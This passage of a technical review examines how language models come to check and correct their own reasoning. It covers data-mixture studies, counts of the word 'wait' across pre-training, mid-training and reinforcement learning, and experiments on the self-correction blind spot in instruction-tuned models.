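### Mixture experiments have not measured judging

All of these interventions added text designed to contain corrections. Developers more often decide how much code, web text or instruction data to include. Several studies have varied these amounts under controlled conditions, and their results could in principle show which ordinary sources teach a model to judge.

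In the largest of these studies, *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) pre-trained 64 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Their best variant with code scored 8.2% higher on reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2% higher on general knowledge, in relative terms, than training on text alone. They also tried adding 21.4 billion tokens of material related to code, including records of changes to programs and threads from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. These are some of the most likely places for a model to see people finding and fixing faults. But the study did not test how well the trained models could judge. Its tests covered knowledge, reasoning, writing code and the quality of open-ended answers, which another model judged.

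In *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, Kodama and Oda (2026) varied the share of instructions and responses in continued pre-training from 0% to 100%. Scores on a conversation benchmark rose most between 0% and 20% and levelled off at around 80%, but GPT-4o assigned those scores. The other tests measured coding and mathematics.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) found that training on more code improved arithmetic and tasks with a formal structure, but could harm purely linguistic tasks and factual knowledge. If judging depends on both careful reasoning and knowledge, a larger share of code could help a model judge mathematics but make it worse at judging factual answers. These experiments did not test that prediction.

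*TiKMiX* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the mixture of training data by estimating how groups of documents influence the model. The method raised the average score on nine benchmarks from about 44% to 45.5%. These benchmarks test knowledge and problem-solving, not whether a model can find a mistake in someone's reasoning.

None of the four studies reports a direct measure of judging or critiquing, so they cannot show how code, forum threads or instruction data affects either ability. Researchers could fill this gap without a new kind of training experiment by giving the models from a mixture study a balanced set of right and wrong solutions to judge.

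## Mid-training, reasoning traces and what reinforcement learning changes

DeepSeek's claim that reflection emerged during RL comes from its 2025 report on R1-Zero, a model it trained by zero-RL. DeepSeek tracked ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that they appeared several times as often as the run went on. It also described an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-evaluate its steps. Kou and colleagues point out that DeepSeek did not adjust its counts for text length. RL often makes solutions longer, and a longer solution contains more of every word. Kou and colleagues also cite later work that found self-reflection in R1-Zero's base model before any RL.

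Researchers still disagree about whether RL teaches a model to check its work or amplifies something the model learned from earlier text. To find out, they need to know what the model did before RL and which text it learned that from.

### One word in 120 models

Kou and colleagues traced where models' use of the word "wait" comes from. They had models solve competition problems from MATH-500 and counted every spelling of the word. Their results cover 120 released or final models. They treated the word as absent if it appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens.

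| Training route | Models that write "wait" | Median per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Post-training, where the base already used the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| RL, where the starting model already used the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
| Unknown starting point, because the base is unreleased | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

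Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across the 18 zero-RL runs, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of them. Other reflective openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace it in the runs the researchers trained themselves.

The clearest comparison is between three models that different teams built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Model | Training after the base | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
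|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Zero-RL | 91.4% | Under 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| QwQ | Fine-tuning, then RL | 89.6% | 4.42 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens and solved as many problems as the other two. A model therefore does not need the word to reach high accuracy on these problems, and how often it writes the word depends heavily on whether it has imitated reasoning traces.

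The accuracy gains are less impressive than they look. Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model scored 10.8% with that project's prompt, but 35.8% and 50.4% with the prompts used for other runs. Some of the gain from RL was probably the model learning to answer in the expected format. This doesn't affect the finding about the word, and the choice of runs has little effect on it. The researchers excluded several runs whose published accuracy they could not reproduce, and including them changes the result from 17 of 18 to 22 of 23.

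OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B was the only fine-tuned model that did not habitually use "wait". It opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Models seem to pick up whatever hesitation words appear in the traces they are trained on.

### What Olmo 3's mid-training contained

Public checkpoints of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model show that it began to use the word "wait" frequently during mid-training. It wrote the word at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens throughout pre-training, 4.03 times after mid-training and 4.94 times after the long-context stage.

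This hundredfold rise needs careful interpretation. The pre-training checkpoints solved fewer than 1% of the problems, so they produced few real solutions in which to reconsider anything. The word also has ordinary uses, and human annotators judged only 2 of 27 examples from pre-training to be reflective, compared with 15 of 27 from after mid-training. Kou and colleagues had decided in advance to describe the later uses as reflective only if the share reached 75%. It did not, so they reported only the counts.

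The list of mid-training data suggests where the word came from. Ettinger and colleagues included nine sets of reasoning traces.

| Traces in the mid-training mix | Tokens | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-reasoning exercises in mathematics and code (two sets) | 840 million | Written by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini |
| Puzzles with answers a program can check | 159 million | Written by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with wrong answers removed |
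| OpenMathReasoning | 850 million | Existing traces that GPT-4.1 edited for clarity |
| QwQ traces | 1.87 billion | Existing traces, filtered |
| General reasoning mix | 1.87 billion | Existing traces, filtered |
| Llama Nemotron traces | 1.25 billion | Existing traces, filtered |
| OpenThoughts2 traces | 1.25 billion | Existing traces, filtered |
| Gemini traces | 246 million | Existing traces, filtered |

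Together these make up about 8.3 billion tokens, or 8% of the mix. That is about 3.3 million documents, counting repeats, more than the 2.3 million examples Olmo 3's reasoning version later trained on in supervised fine-tuning. The team included them to prepare the base model for post-training and zero-RL. Olmo 3's zero-RL run therefore began from a model that had already imitated other reasoning models.

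It is unclear which set supplied the word "wait", but the QwQ traces are at least as likely a source as the meta-reasoning exercises. QwQ-32B writes "wait" 4.42 times per 1,000 tokens, close to Olmo 3's rate after mid-training. The meta-reasoning exercises also seem a likely source because they were designed to teach evaluation and backtracking. However, one of the "backtracking" tasks is to work from an answer back to the original problem, not to abandon a failed approach. To make the exercises, the team annotated existing problems with notes such as common pitfalls and ways to verify the answer, then had the two OpenAI models write traces based on the notes.

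Another test by Ettinger and colleagues shows that a base model can reproduce surface features of its mid-training data. They ran short versions of mid-training on instruction data, with and without the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. The model trained with the tokens wrote them in its answers, and its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 49.4% to 0%, mainly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. Replacing the tokens with ordinary text did little harm. This case differs from that of "wait" because the special tokens were new to the model and "wait" was not.

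A similar test could show whether the traces and instruction data caused the rise of "wait". As the first section described, the team had already trained models on one mix with and without these data, but compared them only on benchmarks. The test would be to count "wait" in the two models' solutions. Removing only the traces would be better still, because it would separate their effect from that of the instruction data.

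Other model families fit the same explanation. The base models MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B, whose developers put reasoning data into pre-training, write "wait" 4.95 and 4.18 times per 1,000 tokens. Olmo 2 rarely wrote the word before supervised fine-tuning and never wrote it afterward.

### How RL decides what to strengthen

Many zero-RL projects use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program or another model marks them, and each solution gets an advantage:

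advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight solutions are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right solutions more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable. If a right solution contains ten "waits", all ten get the same credit, including any that followed a correct step.

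RL can therefore directly strengthen only what the model already writes at least occasionally. The model also learns nothing from a problem if the solutions in a group are all right or all wrong, because the advantages are then all zero. This is common. *SRPO* (Kuaishou Kwaipilot Team, 2025) found that nearly half of the groups in its training batches had identical rewards.

In Olmo 3's zero-RL run, the word "wait" was already common and became much more frequent, rising from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 per 1,000 tokens before falling to 12.4 in the released model. On one problem, the base model used the word 10 times and the final model used it 36 times in a solution only slightly longer. The share of uses written as "Wait," with a capital letter and a comma fell from 89% to 38%, and sentences that began with the word shrank from about 12 words to 6. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?",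 while the final model also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

Some of this increase looks like verbal habit. When Kou and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable words, the final model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29% of its responses reached the length limit. But real checking also increased. In the injected-error test described earlier, "wait" had become a better signal of mistakes, and human annotators found more revisions.

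RL has a much smaller effect when it follows supervised fine-tuning. The rate rose from 3.9 to 4.5 in the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 and fell from 4.5 to 4.2 in the 32-billion version. The models' sensitivity to planted errors also changed much less than in the zero-RL run. The models had already imitated millions of traces, so RL may have had less to add.

How reinforcement learning changes the word's frequency depends on the training recipe as well as the starting model. The word became more frequent in both released zero-RL runs whose base model already used it, Olmo 3's and MiMo's. Kou and colleagues ran their own version of GRPO from the same Olmo 3 base. After 400 steps, the word's rate was 0.81 times the base's, compared with 1.58 times at the same point in the released run. Their recipe had no KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from drifting away from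 its starting point. When they added a small one, the ratio was 0.97, or 1.13 among finished responses, a result they classed as undetermined under criteria set in advance. They did not establish which difference between the recipes was responsible.

### Planting the word and watching it disappear

The most informative experiment in the study controlled both the data and the RL. Kou and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which almost never writes "wait", and fine-tuned it on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 0.03 times after fine-tuning on the same solutions with the word deleted. Because the experiment changed the training data directly, it shows that a few hundred examples are enough to teach the model to use the word.

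The researchers predicted that RL would amplify it. Instead, after 400 steps the model wrote no "waits" in about 3.1 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

Shorter responses could have explained the drop. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward, so RL favored shorter solutions, and the average length fell from 2,466 tokens to 767. The researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and counted only finished responses. The word's frequency still fell, from 7.45 per 1,000 tokens to under 0.01, and accuracy still rose, from 43.9% to 68.2%.

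RL probably removed the word "Wait," without removing any checking. In another version of the 512 solutions, the researchers replaced "Wait," with "Next,", which does not suggest reconsidering anything, and RL removed most of those too, leaving 12% of them. If either word could open the same sentences, the model had probably learned to write "Wait," without learning to check. In Olmo 3, by contrast, "wait" came from traces in which models were working through problems, and it was already more common after errors than after correct steps. The Countdown experiment in the previous section also used traces with actual backtracking and verification, and RL strengthened both.

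### One exception, and the difference between creating and amplifying

One of the 18 zero-RL runs did produce the word "wait". General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Its base model had written it once in 434,190 tokens. The result held under different sampling settings. However, the same recipe gave a final rate of 0.04 on the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, and Kou and colleagues' own recipe gave 0.03 on the 4-billion-parameter base.

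They suggest that the word was latent in this base model because Qwen3's pre-training included extra reasoning and synthetic data. That is plausible, but it makes their thesis harder to test. If a base model that almost never writes a word can still count as its source, few results could show that RL created it.

The wider dispute over RL and reasoning has the same difficulty. Researchers often measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right. Some argue that RL raises only pass@1, and so makes the model more consistent at things it could already do. Others report gains in pass@128 or higher and take these as evidence of new ability. However, pass@128 can also rise sharply on problems the base model could already solve. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and RL raises this to once in ten, pass@128 goes from 12% to almost 100%.

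Language models give every token some probability, so no behaviour has a probability of exactly zero when RL starts. When RL greatly increases the rate of a very rare behaviour, whether it created or amplified that behaviour is partly a matter of definition. In practice, developers need to know whether the base model shows a behaviour often enough for RL to find and reward it.

The evidence about "wait" has other limits. The models that Kou and colleagues compared differ in more than their use of the word, and knowing the training stage at which it appeared does not identify the examples responsible. The zero-RL runs used only models of up to 32 billion parameters and mathematics problems in English. The main limit is that the study tracked a single word, while a model can check its work in other words or, as an earlier section described, recover from an error without mentioning it. We therefore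 can't tell whether the 17 models that learned to solve more problems without saying "wait" also learned to check their work.

### Varying all three stages together

A stronger test controls everything a model learns, from pre-training to RL. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did this with models of 100 million parameters and computer-generated arithmetic problems. Each problem is a network of quantities, presented as a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers at a school. The number of arithmetic operations determines its difficulty. A solution counts as correct only if every step and the final answer are right.

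In the first experiment, models were pre-trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained with RL on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems like those in pre-training, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when it used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which were just beyond the pre-training range and which the base model could sometimes solve. RL on problems that were too easy or too hard was less effective, as the advantage formula would predict. The researchers argue that this explains the conflicting results in the literature, because studies that found no new ability from RL mostly used mathematics and coding tasks that pre-training had already covered well.

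The second experiment varied pre-training and kept RL the same. In pre-training, the models learned to solve problems of every difficulty in one kind of story, but saw only the simplest problems, with two operations, in a second kind. RL then used both kinds equally. When the second kind was missing from pre-training or made up only 0.1% of it, the models failed to transfer the skill to that kind during RL. At 1%, they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

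The third experiment divided a fixed computing budget between mid-training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On problems of that difficulty, using most of the budget for mid-training and a little for RL gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, using most of it for RL, after some mid-training, worked better. Combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems.

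Zhang and colleagues also changed the reward to give credit for valid steps as well as the final answer. This raised pass@1 on the hardest problems by 4% to 5% and reduced the number of right answers that came from invalid reasoning. A program with access to the correct solution marked each step, without using a model's own checks.

These are the best-controlled results on how the stages interact, but they come from very small models and one type of problem, and they cover only problem-solving. The 1% threshold may not apply to other skills or to web text. The study is relevant to checking because it gives a reason why RL might amplify one habit and erase another. The models could not earn rewards in the second story without the skill from pre-training, so RL built on it. The model in the "Wait," experiment could earn rewards just as well without the word, so the rewards did not favor keeping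 it.

If this explanation is right, the kind of problem used in RL should affect whether a model learns to check. *SRPO* gives some evidence that it does. The Kwaipilot Team trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics alone, on code alone and on a mixture, with no instructions to reflect. After RL on mathematics, the model wrote longer solutions and often re-examined its steps. After RL on code, it answered briefly, and in the printed examples it left the space for reasoning empty. All versions had the same pre-training, so the RL problems must have caused the difference.

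The team based these descriptions on case studies, which can mislead. In the team's mathematics example, the model writes "let's reconsider" but then turns to another pair of values rather than correcting a mistake. Still, the result is compatible with the near absence of "wait" in other zero-RL models built on this base, because a model can re-examine a step without using that word.

### Self-verification in a trillion-parameter model

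The strongest claim that RL creates checking comes from an experiment on a much larger model. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied zero-RL to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, which has a trillion parameters. The reward depended only on the final answer and the required format. After the first stage of RL, the model solved 84.2% of the problems in the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The paper reports that the model had spontaneously begun to verify its work by re-examining assumptions, comparing results with known formulas and substituting answers back into the problem.

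Scale may matter. The researchers also trained a 104-billion-parameter model from the same family, which organised its reasoning clearly and verified its answers only after they added a hand-designed reward. The trillion-parameter model did both without that reward. Kou and colleagues tested no models close to that size, so their results cannot rule out that RL has a different effect there.

But Kou and colleagues point out that *Ring-Zero* does not report how often the base already used reflective markers. Tang and colleagues' description of their base as rarely producing step-by-step reasoning is not a measurement. It is also unclear what the base trained on. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the earlier Ling 2.0 models, reports that step-by-step reasoning data in mid-training "pre-activates" their reasoning abilities. If Ling-2.5 trained on similar data, the trillion-parameter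 model may have inherited its habits much as Olmo 3 did. A larger model could also learn more from the same text, which would explain why the smaller one needed an extra reward.

Tang and colleagues give pre-training a large role. Their model sometimes swears or writes that it "might have a brain fart", and they attribute this language to internet forums in the pre-training data. They found that pass@1024 rose early in RL and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as discovery followed by refinement, and describe the knowledge from pre-training as a fixed upper limit on what RL can achieve. This is closer to RL amplifying abilities from pre-training than their account of spontaneous emergence suggests.

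The evidence for self-verification consists of example solutions, and the checks in them vary in quality. In one, the model finds the volume of liquid in a horizontal tank, compares its result with a standard formula and then reviews its integration, starting with "Wait". Its answer and everything it checked were correct. In another, which the researchers use to illustrate how the model guesses when it runs short of space, it has to count the triangles in a 10-by-10 grid with one diagonal. It guesses 20, then uses the language of checking to confirm this wrong answer, referring to a similar problem with the formula 2*n* and concluding "So yes". The right answer is 110, because each of the 11 horizontal lines forms a triangle with the diagonal and 10 of the 11 vertical lines.

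Many of the checks that RL produced may also have been unnecessary. After the first stage, the researchers selected the shortest correct solution to each problem, had the model remove redundant parts such as repeated verification, and fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened solutions. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 84.2% to 88.1%. The model clearly did not need all the checking it had learned to write, though selecting correct solutions could account for some of the gain.

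## Why instruction-tuned models miss errors in their own answers

Models trained mainly to imitate good answers to instructions can leave obvious errors in their own answers, whereas reasoning models often check work that was already right. If an instruction-tuned model's reply to "What is 1 + 1?" begins with "The answer is 3", the model may stop there, but it corrects the same error to 2 when the error is in the user's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, calls this difference the self-correction blind spot and attributes it to the examples in post-training data.

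Earlier work mostly found that models cannot correct themselves when asked to. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no successful case that relied on feedback from a prompted model, except in tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. It also found that large-scale fine-tuning could produce the ability. A model that fails to correct an error may lack the necessary knowledge, or have it and not use it. Tsui tried to distinguish these two causes by putting the same error in two places.

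### The same error in two places

Tsui created an internal error by putting a wrong answer in the model's own turn and letting the model continue. For the matching external error, Tsui put the same words in the user's message and let the model reply. The table shows the average share of problems that 14 open-weight models, none in a reasoning mode, still answered correctly.

| Dataset | Error | Items | Internal | External | Internal, then "Wait" |
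|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | A wrong answer to a trivial question | 286 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | A mistake that GPT-4.1 added to a worked solution | 1,313 | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | A real mistake in a solution by another model | 448 | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot is the share of external accuracy that disappears when the error is internal:

blind spot = 1 − (internal accuracy / external accuracy)

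Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer on 65.2% of GSM8K-SC problems with external errors and 1.9% with internal ones, so its blind spot is 1 − 1.9/65.2, or 97.1%. Because the score is a ratio, a model whose accuracy falls from 90% with external errors to 45% with internal ones has the same blind spot as one whose accuracy falls from 10% to 5%.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across all models and datasets, and was 41.4% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4. Models varied widely, especially on the trivial questions, where Llama 4 Scout fixed 97.6% of internal errors and Qwen3-14B fixed 0.4%.

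Adding "Wait" after the internal error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, with no training. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. The same Qwen3-14B weights can run with or without written reasoning. Averaged over the three datasets, the model recovered from 11.7% of internal errors without reasoning and 84.3% with it. With reasoning off, adding "Wait" raised recovery to 86.8%. The model could evidently solve these problems, but whether it did depended on how its turn continued.

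These scores have the same two weaknesses as Essential AI's test of base models. A model can ignore the wrong answer and solve the question from scratch. The datasets also contain no correct answers, so the scores don't show how often "Wait" would make a model change a correct answer to a wrong one.

Another complication is that an answer such as "The answer is 3" is complete, so the most likely continuation is the end of the turn. An external error comes with a new turn for the model to fill, and "Wait" also keeps the model writing. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot vary role and position in the conversation independently.

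### Asking for an audit every time

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by ending every conversation with the same request to audit the reasoning. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's written thoughts. In some conditions, they also repeated it word for word in a user's message, a calculator's output or a block labelled "memory" in the system message, which normally holds a developer's instructions. They measured how often the model explicitly named the claim and rejected it.

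Llama-3.3-70B never did so when the claim appeared only in its thoughts, but did so 60% of the time when a user's message repeated the claim and 87% of the time when the memory block repeated it. At least one external role produced a significant improvement in 10 of 12 model-task combinations.

Repeating the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's thoughts raised the model's correction rate by only 6.7 percentage points, so repetition alone does not explain the improvement. Marking off the claim with brackets, a "NOTE" or a meaningless tag raised the rate from 16.7% to between 33% and 40%, and the memory block raised it to 70%. A little under half of the improvement therefore came from making the claim stand out, and the rest from its role and label.

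But changing the role had little effect on final answers. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim, so the role mainly affected whether they wrote a critique. This makes it more likely that some of the much larger effect Tsui found on final answers came from whether the model kept writing. The comparison is imperfect, because Chen and colleagues left the model's original working in the conversation, which made the right answer easier to recover. They also used only 30 problems per setting, all chosen because the model had failed to correct the claim when nobody asked for an audit.

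Chen and colleagues conclude that the chat role matters and "Wait" is incidental, because a user's message worked about as well without the word. But they put "Wait" in the user's message, while Tsui put it in the model's turn. The word commits the model to reconsidering only when it appears in the model's own turn.

### Demonstrations without mistakes

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that instruction-tuned models learn to imitate. People who write example answers usually submit polished ones, and people who compare answers prefer the polished ones. Synthetic datasets also contain mostly polished answers because the models that generate them learned from human examples. Instruction-tuning data therefore rarely includes an assistant making a mistake and recovering from it.

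To test whether the data fits this description, Tsui counted seven correction markers, including "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hold on". In five ordinary post-training datasets, the median example had none, and 95% of examples had at most one. In two collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, so the difference per word must be smaller. "But" and "However" also have many uses other than correction.

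One of the five datasets is the supervised fine-tuning mixture for Olmo 2. As the previous section described, Olmo 2 occasionally wrote "wait" before this fine-tuning and never afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore suppress a habit learned in pre-training, as well as failing to teach it. This is only a correlation, since the mixture also changes many other things about how a model answers.

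### Adding traces of correction

Tsui tested the explanation by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts, a collection of reasoning traces. This reduced the average blind spot by 76.0%. The fine-tuning used LoRA, the lightweight method that had failed to teach correction in the retry-data experiments.

Tsui also tested two Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 600,000 reasoning trajectories. Their blind spots were on average 84.1% smaller than those of the ordinary instruction-tuned models. The table lists internal accuracy and then external accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter models.

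| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | After 5,306 traces | DeepSeek's version, 600,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 13.6% / 79.7% | 61.9% / 67.8% | 46.2% / 90.6% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1.9% / 65.2% | 36.3% / 55.6% | 59.9% / 69.2% |
| PRM800K-SC | 2.0% / 18.1% | 23.2% / 29.5% | 48.9% / 49.1% |
| Average blind spot | 89.6% | 21.6% | 21.0% |

The small dataset reduced the blind spot about as much as one with over 100 times as many examples. But DeepSeek's model recovered from far more internal errors on the two harder datasets. The ratio doesn't show this difference because the model's external accuracy was higher too. The ratio also overstates the improvement in the smaller experiment, since external accuracy fell on two of the three datasets. Most of that improvement is still real, because internal accuracy rose sharply on all three.

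The first test is stronger because it changes the training data for a single model. The second compares separately trained models, and DeepSeek built its 8-billion-parameter version from the Llama base model rather than the instruction-tuned one. The second test therefore shows that a model can learn from reasoning traces without acquiring much of a blind spot, but it does not show that the traces removed one.

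More than 98% of the 5,306 traces came from non-mathematical subjects, because Tsui excluded traces longer than 1,024 tokens and most of the mathematical ones were longer. The model still improved on mathematics, so it had probably learned a general habit of reconsidering rather than facts or methods that helped with the test problems.

Reasoning traces also differ from ordinary answers in length, format and the amount of working they show, any of which could keep a model writing past its first answer. Tsui ran a control with the error-correction content removed and concluded that this content accounted for "a large share" of the reduction. The rest came from other features of the traces. One of these may be the elimination of wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which stayed in the control data. Considering an option and then rejecting it is much like correcting a mistake, so the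 control may understate the effect of correction if eliminations are counted as corrections. The result supports the data explanation but doesn't show how much of the 76.0% reduction came from explicit corrections. A control that also removed the eliminations and matched the original traces in length would give a cleaner estimate.

### The role direction and the effect of "Wait"

If the model represents its own text differently from a user's, the difference should be visible in its hidden states. Tsui looked for it with the subtraction method that Zhu and colleagues used for revision markers, comparing the hidden states at the last token of internal and external errors. This gave a direction associated with the conversational role. Tsui then shifted the model's hidden state towards the external side while it processed internal errors.

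A shift along this direction, at three times the original difference, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on internal errors in GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. The direction also worked on the other two datasets. But it accounts for only part of the blind spot, since the same model reached 65.2% on external errors.

With a stronger shift, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as though its own answer had been a user's message. The direction may therefore represent "someone else's turn has just ended" as much as "someone else wrote this". The experiment cannot distinguish these, for the same reason that the benchmark cannot.

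"Wait" seems to work differently. It moved the hidden state along the role direction by only 0.09 of the original difference in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen2.5-7B, yet it greatly improved correction in both. Tsui suggests that "Wait" works through an association learned in pre-training, where such words precede a reconsideration. That would fit the experiments on reflection in base models. The measurement covers only one layer, so the two effects could still converge in later layers.

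### A critique vector in reasoning models

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* examined the silent recoveries described earlier, in which a model's reasoning contains an uncorrected error but its final answer is right. The researchers compared the model's average hidden states during these answers with those during right answers that followed correct reasoning. They call the difference a critique vector. As the first section described, adjusting this vector strengthens or weakens error detection.

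In one DeepSeek model, the vector raises the likelihood of "Wait" the most, followed by several words for "but" and "however". In Qwen3-4B, the words it makes more likely include "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually".

A simple classifier could separate the two groups of hidden states almost perfectly. However, only one group had followed corrupted reasoning, so the classifier could have detected the corruption rather than the recovery. Recovered and unrecovered cases reportedly also looked different from each other, even though both followed corrupted reasoning. This makes it less likely that corruption alone explains the classifier's result.

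The models could also have recovered by ignoring their reasoning and solving the problem again. The researchers hid the original question so that the models had to rely on the corrupted reasoning, and some recoveries still occurred. So the vector is probably involved in detecting errors. But it comes from reasoning models, and this experiment doesn't show whether instruction-tuned models contain the same vector or whether "Wait" activates it. Comparing the critique vector with the change that "Wait" produces inside one instruction-tuned model would help answer both questions.

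### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that models miss their own errors because the errors grow as the text continues. Let *h*ₜ be the hidden state at token *t*. The matrix *J*ₜ describes how a small change in the previous state affects this one, and the product of these matrices describes the effect over a whole text:

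*F* = *J*ₜ × … × *J*₂ × *J*₁

The spectral radius of *F*, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. After *F* acts twice on a disturbance in the corresponding direction, the disturbance is 0.64 times its original size if ρ is 0.8, and 1.69 times if ρ is 1.3. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because a growing error influences the model's later predictions until the error looks correct.

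The argument assumes that each *J*ₜ has a limited size, that *F* has a single largest eigenvalue, and that each hidden state equals the previous token's state plus an update. A standard transformer, the type of network behind these models, does not meet the last assumption. Each of its layers adds an update to the output of the layer below, and attention passes information between tokens.

Petrova and Vejsiu estimated ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two instruction-tuned models with blind spots above 60%, and at 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%. If these estimates are sound, ρ could be a useful sign of the blind spot, though not necessarily its cause. This would be compatible with the data explanation, since training on different data could change ρ.

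However, the proposed mechanism does not fit the benchmark. In the theory, an external error is fixed text, while an internal error is a disturbance that arises as the model writes. Self-Correction Bench inserts both kinds of error as fixed text. The theory also treats an error that grows as one the model fails to detect, but an error with larger effects could be easier to notice.

The account of "Wait" has a more serious problem. Petrova and Vejsiu give each marker a strength κ and claim that it triggers correction only if

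κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Their proof derives the opposite inequality. The formula also gives a threshold of zero or less whenever ρ is at least 1, and by their theorem a blind spot exists only in that case. They explain why "Wait" works using a ρ of 0.95, although they measured 1.22 and 1.31 in the instruction-tuned models.

They also claim that imitating examples raises ρ and that lowering it requires reinforcement learning. But one of their two "RL" models is a DeepSeek model that learned by fine-tuning on reasoning traces, so its low blind spot supports Tsui's explanation better than theirs.

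### Does fine-tuning teach correction or switch it on?

The effects of "Wait", the role direction and Qwen3's reasoning mode show that models can recover from many planted errors without further training. Training on a few thousand traces may therefore have led models to use an ability they already had. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction* found that fine-tuning on a few samples also helped with a different failure, in which models waver between answers when asked to reconsider, and so few samples seem more likely to change a habit than to teach a new skill.

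The case is much weaker for errors that models make themselves. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected in mathematics and factual questions, then presented them to the models as a user's errors. The models reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. Activating an existing ability might fix some of these errors, but the 64.5% figure is of little use for estimating how many. The models may have lacked the knowledge to fix the others, or may have needed a different prompt.

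Wu and colleagues found a similar limit when they fine-tuned models on planted errors. They designed the errors to resemble the models' own, and for multiplication the generator could reproduce at least 95% of the mistakes the models made. Yet a Qwen model that corrected 99% of planted errors corrected only 40% of those made by a copy trained on clean solutions. It noticed 78% of the copy's errors, but often repeated the same mistake after saying it had made one. This is compatible with Tsui's results, because Tsui's fine-tuned model also did well on errors it had not made.

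A model's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones also matters. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2025) treats keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones as separate abilities, and finds that prompts could improve one at the expense of the other. Changing the format of the fine-tuning data improved both compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Making the model readier to object would not improve both, so the data must have changed more than its threshold for objecting.

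Tsui's figures allow a rough test of the two explanations. If fine-tuning only activates an existing ability, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on internal errors should not exceed what the original model could achieve under the best conditions. On SCLI5 and GSM8K-SC, the fine-tuned model's internal accuracy stayed well below the original's external accuracy. On PRM800K-SC it reached 23.2%, compared with 18.1% for the original on external errors and 19.4% with "Wait", a difference small enough to be due to chance. These results don't require a new skill, although external accuracy on PRM800K-SC also rose, from 18.1% to 29.5%, which suggests that the model had become better at solving the problems.

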